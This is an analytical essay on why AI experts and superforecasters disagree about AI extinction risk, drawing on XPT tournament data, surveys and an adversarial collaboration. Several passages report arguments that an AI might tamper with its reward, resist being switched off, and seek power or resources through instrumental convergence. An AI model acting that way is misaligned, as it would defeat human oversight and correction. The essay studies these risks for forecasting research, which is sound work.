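Experts on AI risk publish probabilities and argue about the reasons for them, so they share much more than a yes or no. XPT participants wrote millions of words of rationales. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with a version in which people can see earlier signals as well as earlier choices. In that version, even someone who follows the crowd reveals a signal to others, and enough contrary signals eventually overturn a mistaken consensus.

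A cascade should also leave people in agreement, whereas the estimates of most of the XPT's AI experts ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. A small amount of new public information may reverse a cascade, because people in it can work out that the consensus rests on very little information. But months of argument with superforecasters hardly changed the experts' estimates.

This stubbornness would make more sense if people didn't realise how much their colleagues were copying others. They would then count each copied opinion as new evidence and become more confident than they would be in the model. Bikhchandani and colleagues associate rigid conformity with other causes, such as penalties for dissent or a preference for doing what others do. These could keep a community's estimates high or low even without a cascade.

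### Group polarisation

In psychology, group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. One cause is that people who want to be seen as good members of the group may try to hold views slightly more extreme than its average. Another is that they mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Suppose ten people each know five arguments about AI that the others don't, four for danger and one against. After a long discussion, everyone knows 40 arguments for danger and ten against. Although nobody has said anything false, each of them is likely to be more worried than before.

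That would be reasonable if the 50 arguments were a fair sample of those that exist, but a mistake if the group had formed around people who found the alarming ones interesting.

The XPT offers a rough test of polarisation, because experts and superforecasters first worked in separate teams. Polarisation should have raised the experts' estimates during that stage and lowered the superforecasters'. Over the whole tournament, the superforecasters' median fell slightly, but the experts' median also fell, by half. These changes also reflect the later stage in mixed teams and people dropping out, so they can't rule out polarisation. FRI could test this better by comparing the same people's forecasts from just before and just after the separate stage. Polarisation could also have happened years earlier, in the offices and online forums where the experts formed their views.

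### Deference and published estimates

A researcher who specialises in one part of the problem may take her overall estimate from someone who seems to have thought about all of it. This is sensible, since nobody can check everything, but it makes her estimate less useful to anyone who has already counted the other person's. Some XPT experts openly relied on Toby Ord's figures. There is little published evidence on how many AI-risk researchers do the same, and a survey that asked only for a probability wouldn't reveal it.

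Published estimates can also anchor people who don't mean to defer to anyone. One reader of the XPT report noticed that participants received a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, and suggested that experts had stayed close to that number while superforecasters felt freer to depart from it. The experts' initial median of 6% fits this explanation. However, the superforecasters received the same list and started at 0.5%, so the list could have produced the gap only if the experts trusted it more. The experts may also have held similar views before they saw the list.

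FRI could test for anchoring by giving the list to only half of the participants in a future tournament.

### How many independent opinions there are

Cascades, polarisation and deference all make the members of a group likely to be wrong in the same direction. A simple formula shows how much this reduces the value of a large group. Let n be the number of people and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they all make the same mistake. If each person's error has variance σ², the variance of the error in their average is

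σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent people would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would be as informative as the group:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 29 experts whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 29/15, or about two people. The table gives the result for other correlations and for two larger groups. The last column uses the 1,321 researchers who answered the most widely asked extinction question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

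| Correlation between errors | 29 AI experts | 88 superforecasters | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 88 | 1,321 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

However large the group, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent people. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 1,321 researchers barely more informative than 88 superforecasters. (The formula is for an average and assumes that everyone is equally accurate. A median behaves similarly, though not identically.)

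The experts' errors could be strongly correlated even though their answers varied widely, because differences between experts show only the part of the error that they don't share. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, the shared part is typically as large as the individual part. For the 27 experts whose answers ranged evenly from 0.1% to nearly 100%, the individual part has a standard deviation of about 0.87 orders of magnitude, or a factor of seven. A shared error of the same size would account for almost all of the eightfold gap.

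Nobody knows the value of ρ for extinction forecasts. Researchers could estimate it for short-run AI questions by checking how often members of a group erred in the same direction, but people who make independent mistakes about next year's benchmarks could still make the same mistake about 2100. The formula also doesn't show whether a shared error makes the group's estimate too high or too low.

### Whose change of mind would matter

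The most direct evidence that peers matter comes from the adversarial collaboration. Participants considered dozens of possible events, nearly all due to be settled by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened. FRI then calculated how much each participant should expect to learn from finding out whether each event happened.

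Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the probability of AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say they had halved their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe. The table shows each group's median answers. FRI calculated the last column from participants' other answers.

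| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | Skeptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Skeptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

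Even the most informative questions were worth only a small fraction as much as learning whether AI would in fact cause a catastrophe. For the median skeptic, learning whether superforecasters had changed their minds was worth 1.15% as much. For the median concerned participant, the alignment researchers' question was worth 2.43% as much. These were also quick forecasts, and FRI suggested spending about ten minutes on each.

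The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offers two explanations. People may defer to their social or intellectual peers, or they may assume that if people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds by 2030, something surprising must have caused it. FRI thinks the second is more likely. Participants' answers support this, because most of them seem to have considered everything the event would imply about the world in 2030, not just the event itself. A skeptic who imagined superforecasters putting the risk at 5% was probably also imagining that an AI system had done something alarming.

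A concerned participant called Riley would lower a forecast of 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers halved theirs. Riley could be copying them or trusting them to judge new evidence correctly, and the numbers fit both explanations. To distinguish them, experimenters could describe the same new finding to everyone and tell only a random half that their peers had changed their minds because of it. If that half changed their forecasts much more, peers' opinions would matter beyond the finding itself.

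The skeptics' indifference to alignment researchers is also hard to interpret. FRI asked how skeptics would respond if the researchers became less worried, which gives someone whose estimate is already 0.1% little reason to go lower. It didn't ask whether skeptics would become more worried if the researchers doubled their estimates. But there was some distrust among the skeptics. One of them, called Gus, said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him. If they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why he should be swayed if they changed their minds, though it would depend on their reasons.

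### Overestimating how worried others are

People who spend most of their time with like-minded colleagues may lose track of what everyone else thinks. A researcher whose friends mostly put the risk of AI extinction at 20% could easily take that for a typical estimate. Karger and colleagues found a sign of this in the XPT, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it.

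However, people can also make this mistake outside a closed community. Someone with a high estimate who assumes that others agree with her will guess too high even if she has worked alone.

Overestimating other people's forecasts could also raise a person's own. Someone who privately leans towards 5%, but thinks most informed people say 30%, may settle on 15%. If this was common, seeing the real forecasts should have lowered the highest estimates. XPT participants saw other teams' conclusions, and the experts' median fell, but by too little to suggest that many of them had relied on mistaken beliefs about what others thought.

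### The superforecasters' own community

Superforecasters also learned forecasting in a shared setting, and enough of them know one another's habits that they can predict one another's answers well. If they have a blind spot about AI, many of them probably share it. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, all 88 who forecast AI extinction risk would together provide about as much information as two independent people, as would the experts as a group.

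The skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, relied on superforecasters' opinions at least as much as the concerned group relied on those of alignment researchers. The skeptics' second most informative question was whether a panel of top superforecasters in 2030 would be more than 90% sure that a technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100. The concerned group would also take some notice if superforecasters became more worried.

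Studying good forecasters outside this community would help separate its influence from that of forecasting skill. Rosenberg and colleagues mention that several concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions. One reader of the XPT results made a similar point about Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and much higher estimates of AI risk. These examples show that forecasters with strong records don't always give low estimates. They don't show what a typical good forecaster would think, because FRI chose its concerned participants for being worried and Samotsvety's members could influence one another too.

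### When agreement is evidence

Experts also agree when they are right. If every engineer who inspects a bridge thinks it is unsafe, the most likely reason is that it is unsafe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with the same priors and common knowledge of one another's estimates and rationality must reach the same estimate. People who agree for this reason are not herding. But the paper notes doubts about applying the theorem to real disputes, especially about the assumption of identical priors. Experts and superforecasters clearly don't meet all of its conditions, since they saw one another's forecasts and still disagreed.

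Keeping a belief after debating opponents doesn't prove that a community is closed, because adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in these collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

When people base their judgments on the same evidence, their agreement adds less than their number suggests. If ten doctors see a fracture on the same X-ray, the image very likely shows one, but their agreement doesn't show that the X-ray is filed under the right patient's name. Similarly, if AI experts have all read the same few arguments, their agreement may show that those arguments are persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a false assumption that all the arguments share.

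Forecasts from people who haven't seen anyone else's numbers would help to distinguish herding from independent judgment. The XPT's first forecasts come close, but participants had the list of earlier estimates, and many experts had known their colleagues' views for years. A cleaner study would recruit mathematicians or physicists who had never followed the debate and give them technical material about AI that both sides had agreed on, with every probability removed. After the recruits had made their estimates alone, the researchers would show some of them the experts' median, others the superforecasters', and the rest neither, then ask everyone again. If the arguments alone lead to one group's estimate, most recruits' first estimates should be near it. If the first estimates vary widely and then move towards whichever median each recruit sees, much of the agreement within each community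 could come from members knowing one another's numbers.

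## What AI experts may know that superforecasters do not

AI experts may also agree with one another because they know something that outsiders don't. People who train AI systems see failures that the press never reports, and may have good technical reasons to expect worse ones later. If this explains the gap, experts and superforecasters should disagree most about technical questions, and experts should forecast AI developments more accurately than superforecasters do.

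For AI to cause human extinction, roughly four things have to happen:

1. Someone builds a very capable AI system.
2. The system pursues goals that are harmful to people.
3. The safeguards against it fail.
4. It is able to kill nearly everyone, and does.

The probability of extinction is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gave them 60%, 50%, 40% and 25% would arrive at 3%, the AI experts' median. A second person who thought each step only 60% as likely as the first person did would arrive at 0.39%, almost exactly the superforecasters' median. An eightfold gap can therefore come from four modest disagreements or from a single large one. (The percentages are invented, because the XPT didn't ask about these steps.)

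### What technical knowledge could add at each step

XPT teams wrote down their members' main arguments about AI, and Hadshar summarises them without separating the experts' arguments from the superforecasters'.

Technical knowledge should help most with the first step. Some participants doubted that making existing systems larger would produce human-level AI, citing earlier predictions that had failed. Others were impressed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it. Someone who understands how such models work is better placed to judge whether this was a sign of further progress. Peter McCluskey recalled a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, the participant began to think the problem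 might be solvable. But this was McCluskey's main success of this kind, and he saw little evidence that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't.

On the second step, some participants argued that an AI would have no ill intent and might ignore people as people ignore ants, or look for resources in space. Others replied that it could be dangerous without malice. A system trained to maximise a reward might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it, and would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

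*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets out the theory behind this reply. According to the orthogonality principle, a system of any intelligence can have any final goal, so greater intelligence won't by itself make an AI benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any open-ended goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Developers also have to train a system on an imperfect measure of what they want, and it may end up with goals different from the ones they tried to train into it. Growiec and Prettner are economists, so people outside AI can learn these arguments, but it is harder for them to judge how well the arguments describe the systems that companies build.

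The third step depends on politics and business as well as engineering. Researchers may know whether they could detect a dangerous system before releasing it, but they have no special insight into whether governments would regulate it or whether generals would give it control of weapons. One XPT participant saw no reason to involve AI in nuclear launches, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays that make faster decisions useless. Another thought militaries would want faster decisions. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about governments and conflicts, so they may know more about this step than AI researchers do.

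For the fourth step, the useful knowledge is mostly about biology, logistics and warfare. Participants pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand people, twice the XPT's threshold for extinction. One compared these people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. Another doubted that even a very intelligent system could create a new pathogen without a lot of laboratory work. Participants on the other side suggested that people could die as a side effect, for example if an AI removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI, unlike a pandemic, might deliberately hunt down survivors.

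These arguments about remote survivors probably explain little of the gap, because both groups thought extinction was roughly a fifth to a quarter as likely as catastrophe.

### One specialist and the superforecasters, premise by premise

A separate exercise did ask superforecasters about individual steps. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, had written a report that divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their final medians, from May 2023, with his original estimates. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and all the premises have a deadline of 2070.

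| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and understand its strategic situation becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power in harmful ways | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
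| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% on their figures and 25% on his, a fiftyfold difference.

These superforecasters took the problem of building AI safely seriously, despite any gaps in their knowledge of AI. They doubted that a badly designed system would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that the damage would then end human control. Technical knowledge helps answer both questions, because a more capable system would be harder to stop, but so does knowledge of how governments and armies respond to a crisis. Carlsmith considers the last premise of his argument substantially a matter of ethics,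 on which neither AI experts nor superforecasters have a track record.

Carlsmith is only one person, and other specialists might disagree with superforecasters at different steps. The superforecasters' numbers also weren't entirely consistent. They gave all six premises a 1% chance of being true, five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that dividing the risk into steps like these may bias estimates downwards, because it treats safety as the default rather than something people have to achieve.

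Good Judgment had classed ten of the first 21 reviewers as AI experts. If superforecasters give low estimates because they don't know enough about AI, those ten should have given higher ones. Before any group discussion, their median probability that all six premises were true was 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave a single number. The AI experts were more worried about the difficulty of building safe systems (65%, compared with 40% for the non-experts) but less worried that unsafe ones would do a trillion dollars of damage (13.5%, compared with 40%). With such small groups, these differences could be due to chance, but they are not evidence that knowing more about AI raises a superforecaster's overall estimate.

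Carlsmith suspects that much of the disagreement is over how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations matter. Reading a technical paper could alert someone to a consideration they had missed, but it would help them less in deciding how much weight to give it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. It found that progress in many AI capabilities, and AI's near-term economic effects, were not strong cruxes for either side. The concerned group's main cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. An alignment researcher could therefore explain her field perfectly without resolving most of the skeptics' doubts.

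### If AGI arrives by 2070

The XPT's postmortem survey, taken after the tournament, helps separate disagreement about the first step from disagreement about the rest. Participants estimated the risk of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070, and also if transformative AI did. FRI defined transformative AI as any scenario in which a year's world economic output is more than 15% above the highest of any earlier year. The table gives the medians that Hadshar reports, with the respondents' forecasts from the tournament itself in the first row.

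| Assumption | Extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in natural log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 9 | 2.2 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 6% | 1% | 6 | 1.8 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 3 | 1.1 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The two groups disagree about more than when AGI will arrive. Assuming its arrival removed only about a sixth of the gap in their forecasts of extinction by 2100, measured in log-odds, and assuming the arrival of transformative AI removed about half.

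The experts' estimate was lower for transformative AI than for AGI, which is odd because economic growth of 15% a year sounds like the more dramatic change. Perhaps they took such growth as a sign that people were still alive and in charge of the economy. Only 23 experts answered, so a few people's interpretations could also account for the difference.

A larger problem is that the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the questionnaire's question did not name a cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, even without assuming AGI, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1% and experts had put it at 6% (the 6% covers all 80 experts, not just the AI specialists). The apparent rise from 0.225% to 1% may therefore come partly or wholly from counting other causes. If so, assuming AGI closed even less of the gap than it appears to in the table.

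If the answers are taken at face value, the superforecasters' doubts about AGI could explain only part of the gap. In the same questionnaire, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%. If they had been certain of it, their estimate of extinction would have risen to 1%, half of the 2% that the experts gave without assuming AGI.

Superforecasters' AGI forecasts also vary by group and date. In May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. If AGI came by then, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, so the 6% doesn't contradict the 3% in the postmortem survey.

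Experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, with AI only assisting human workers, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans.

Suppose everyone accepted the 2% and the 10%, and disagreed only about how likely each scenario was. Someone who gave rapid progress a 50% chance, and slow progress the rest, would put catastrophe at 6%. Someone who gave it a 20% chance would say 3.6%. The first estimate is only 1.7 times the second, whereas the XPT's experts and superforecasters were nearly sixfold apart on catastrophe by 2100. Even a person certain of rapid progress and a person certain of slow progress would be only fivefold apart. (The calculation leaves out LEAP's moderate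 scenario, and people who expected slow progress to 2030 could still disagree about what happens later.)

Much of the disagreement in the panelists' written reasons also concerns what happens after the first step. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective laws before a disaster reached that scale.

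### Who forecast AI progress better

If the experts knew more about AI, they should have been better at predicting it. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known outcomes, including four about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups' answers with what happened. Three of these were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The fourth question was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

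| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would probably be wrong about all four. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. It is safer to treat them as closer to a single surprise, which the experts thought about two and a half times as likely as the superforecasters did.

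Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so some combination of knowledge and effort evidently helps.

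The questions on climate technology offer another reason for caution. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes a year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it, and the experts were more accurate about AI because progress there happened to be surprisingly fast.

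*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters estimated the cost of the largest AI training run at $35 million, while the experts estimated $60 million, the same as an earlier estimate by the research group Epoch AI. But these experts included people who specialised in other risks, so the better estimate didn't come from AI specialists alone. Both groups also expected spending to grow by at most 20% a year, while Epoch expected 34% to 91%.

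### How much the AI experts knew about machine learning

One objection to all these comparisons is that many of the XPT's "AI experts" may not have been experts in machine learning, the field that produces modern AI. FRI recruited people for their knowledge of the risk, and a philosopher or policy analyst could know the arguments for AI risk well without ever training a model. One person who believed he had been selected for the tournament described himself as "not an academic, superforecaster, or in any way involved or qualified whatsoever". It isn't clear whether FRI counted him as an expert, but his account suggests the screening wasn't always strict.

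If the objection is right, the XPT provides less evidence about the effect of technical knowledge. Knowledge the experts didn't have can't explain their high estimates, and the fact that they were about as accurate overall as superforecasters doesn't show that machine-learning researchers would have done no better.

An earlier experiment did include such researchers. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his results. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated it most. Steinhardt's own forecasts, which drew on his knowledge of the field, were among the best calibrated, meaning that their probabilities most closely matched how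 often the predicted outcomes occurred, but so were those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

This is better evidence that technical knowledge helps than anything in the XPT, although the Metaculus result shows that people can do well without being specialists. Forecasters may also be catching up. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was still 20 percentage points too low.

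The published AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys were nearly as worried as the XPT's experts, so a lack of machine-learning expertise probably doesn't explain the experts' worry.

### From capabilities to extinction

Benchmark forecasts test knowledge of only part of the first step towards extinction, because a system that wins a mathematics medal may still be unable to run a company or a laboratory. Even someone who forecasts the whole first step correctly may misjudge the risk of extinction. Similarly, someone who correctly predicted in 1900 how fast cars would become could still have been badly wrong about how many people they would kill, because that also depended on roads, drivers, seat belts and traffic law.

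Accuracy doesn't even carry over reliably from one measure of AI progress to another. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy of a Metaculus tournament found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Raising all AI forecasts after the benchmark surprises would have made some of them less accurate. Forecasters' short-run accuracy in the XPT also didn't predict their long-run risk estimates.

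The experts' better record on AI capabilities would matter more if the two groups had agreed about the steps from AGI to extinction. A superforecaster who accepted that AGI was coming, but still trusted armies and governments to contain it, would have no reason to adopt the experts' estimate of extinction risk. The disagreement about when AGI will arrive may be tested by an XPT question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the superforecasters' own answers in the postmortem survey suggest that their estimate of extinction by 2100 should rise to about 1%, unless being so wrong about AGI also leads them to doubt their beliefs about the later steps.

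## Time spent on the question

Superforecasters who trust armies and governments to contain AGI may have reached that view after only a few hours' thought. If so, they gave low probabilities of extinction because they had spent little time on the arguments for AI risk, and they would give higher ones after more study. They would need more time rather than more technical knowledge, because people can follow most of these arguments without knowing how to train a model.

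If this explanation is right, superforecasters' estimates should rise as they study the question, while experts' estimates should stay roughly the same because experts already know the arguments. Superforecasters with low estimates should also be unable to explain well why other people's estimates are high.

### How much attention AI got in the XPT

Scott Alexander suggested this explanation in Astral Codex Ten. He suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

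He quotes at length from Peter McCluskey's LessWrong account of the tournament. McCluskey took part as a superforecaster but was more worried about AI than most of the others. He thought the tournament spread its efforts at persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would rather have ignored most of the 59 and argued about when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

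Someone who spent 50 hours on the tournament would have averaged a little over three hours per question across 15 questions, or about 50 minutes per question across all 59.

McCluskey couldn't get the superforecasters who dismissed recent progress in AI as hype to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Damien Laird, another participant, noticed that people posted fewer comments and chat messages as the tournament went on. Another recalled that only about a third of his group took part in the discussion, and a biology expert admitted going along with everyone else's AI forecasts. One participant who was less worried about AI thought that most of the worried ones had only a superficial grasp of machine learning, and that the tournament gave people no good way to find out why they disagreed.

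These recollections come from a few people who chose to write about the tournament, and each saw only a small part of it. They make it plausible that the discussion of AI was thin. But thin discussion would leave both experts and superforecasters poorly informed about each other's arguments, so it explains the gap only if the superforecasters had more to learn than the experts did.

### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

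If people give low estimates because they have spent little time on the arguments, AI experts who have never studied safety should be less worried than those who have. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested this by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

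Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety: the alignment problem, instrumental convergence, scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

| Idea | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
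|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

(The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. According to its results, that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

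Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But his data would look the same if people who already feared AI were more likely to read the research, or if a third factor produced both the knowledge and the worry. The safety researchers, for example, had joined a programme where they would learn the vocabulary and meet worried colleagues. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the academics averaged 3.3. There were at most about ten safety researchers, but they alone could account for more than half of the correlation if they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else.

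Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has thought about the idea. About half of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Since 63% barely knew that term, at least one respondent in seven must have accepted the idea while barely knowing its name.

Part of the survey did separate cause from effect, because Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, so existing worry didn't determine who read which. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. However, only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per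 text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, which few people would expect from less than five minutes of reading.

### Eight weeks on a single question

FRI designed the 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to answer the complaint that XPT participants hadn't engaged with one another enough. FRI asked the 22 participants to spend three to ten hours a week on AI risk for eight weeks and paid them by the hour. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31.

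The skeptics first read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world, and other material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. If the skeptics' estimates had been low because they hadn't seen enough of the case for AI risk, this programme should have raised those estimates.

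| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast, start and end | 0.10%, 0.12% | 25%, 20% |
| Mean forecast, start and end | 0.54%, 0.46% | 28.4%, 23.8% |
| Participants who raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Participants who lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

(A sixth skeptic also gave a higher number at the end, but only to correct a typing error.)

Almost as many skeptics lowered their forecasts as raised them, and their mean fell. If the small rise in their median is taken at face value, 80 hours of work increased the odds by a fifth. At that rate, a superforecaster would need more than 900 hours, or over five months of full-time work, to move from 0.38% to the XPT experts' 3%. The concerned group's median moved further in log-odds after less than half as many hours, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

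### What each side understood

At the end of the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then grouped the answers. The skeptics attributed these arguments to the concerned group:

- Powerful technology that people understand poorly is inherently risky.
- Base rates are of little use in an unprecedented situation.
- AI has been advancing very fast.
- Alignment is a hard technical problem.
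- Instrumental convergence may be likely.
- Competition gives developers reasons to be careless.

The last five closely match arguments that the concerned participants made themselves. The skeptics missed only one heading on the concerned participants' own list, that survival would require many things to go right, and FRI quotes just one person making that point. One skeptic, Blake, wrote in character, complaining of the "smug dismissiveness" of "the risk-skeptic team".

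The concerned participants described the skeptics' case slightly less completely. They knew the skeptics thought that extinction would require many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, that the evidence was mostly theoretical, and that people would probably bring dangerous systems under control. But FRI's grouping of their answers has no heading for the skeptics' argument that 2100 is too soon. The skeptics seem to have understood the concerned participants' case at least as well as the concerned participants understood theirs.

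FRI itself judged how similar these lists were, and a person can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing. Some participants said the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to acquire. They regard the project as moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other.

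### Why the concerned participants lowered their forecasts

Three concerned participants said they lowered their forecasts because society was taking AI more seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a public statement by leading figures in the field had made a slowdown of AI research seem more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because the relevant people's response had exceeded the participant's already high expectations.

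The third participant lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation and realising they had largely left it out of the original. This seems less like a reaction to the news. Skeptics had been arguing that society would respond to the danger, which may have prompted the rethink, although the participant didn't credit them.

Of the other three who lowered their forecasts, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a less severe AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Arguments made during the project may have influenced a few of these changes, but the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20% is poor evidence that debate brings the two sides together.

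### Two working weeks

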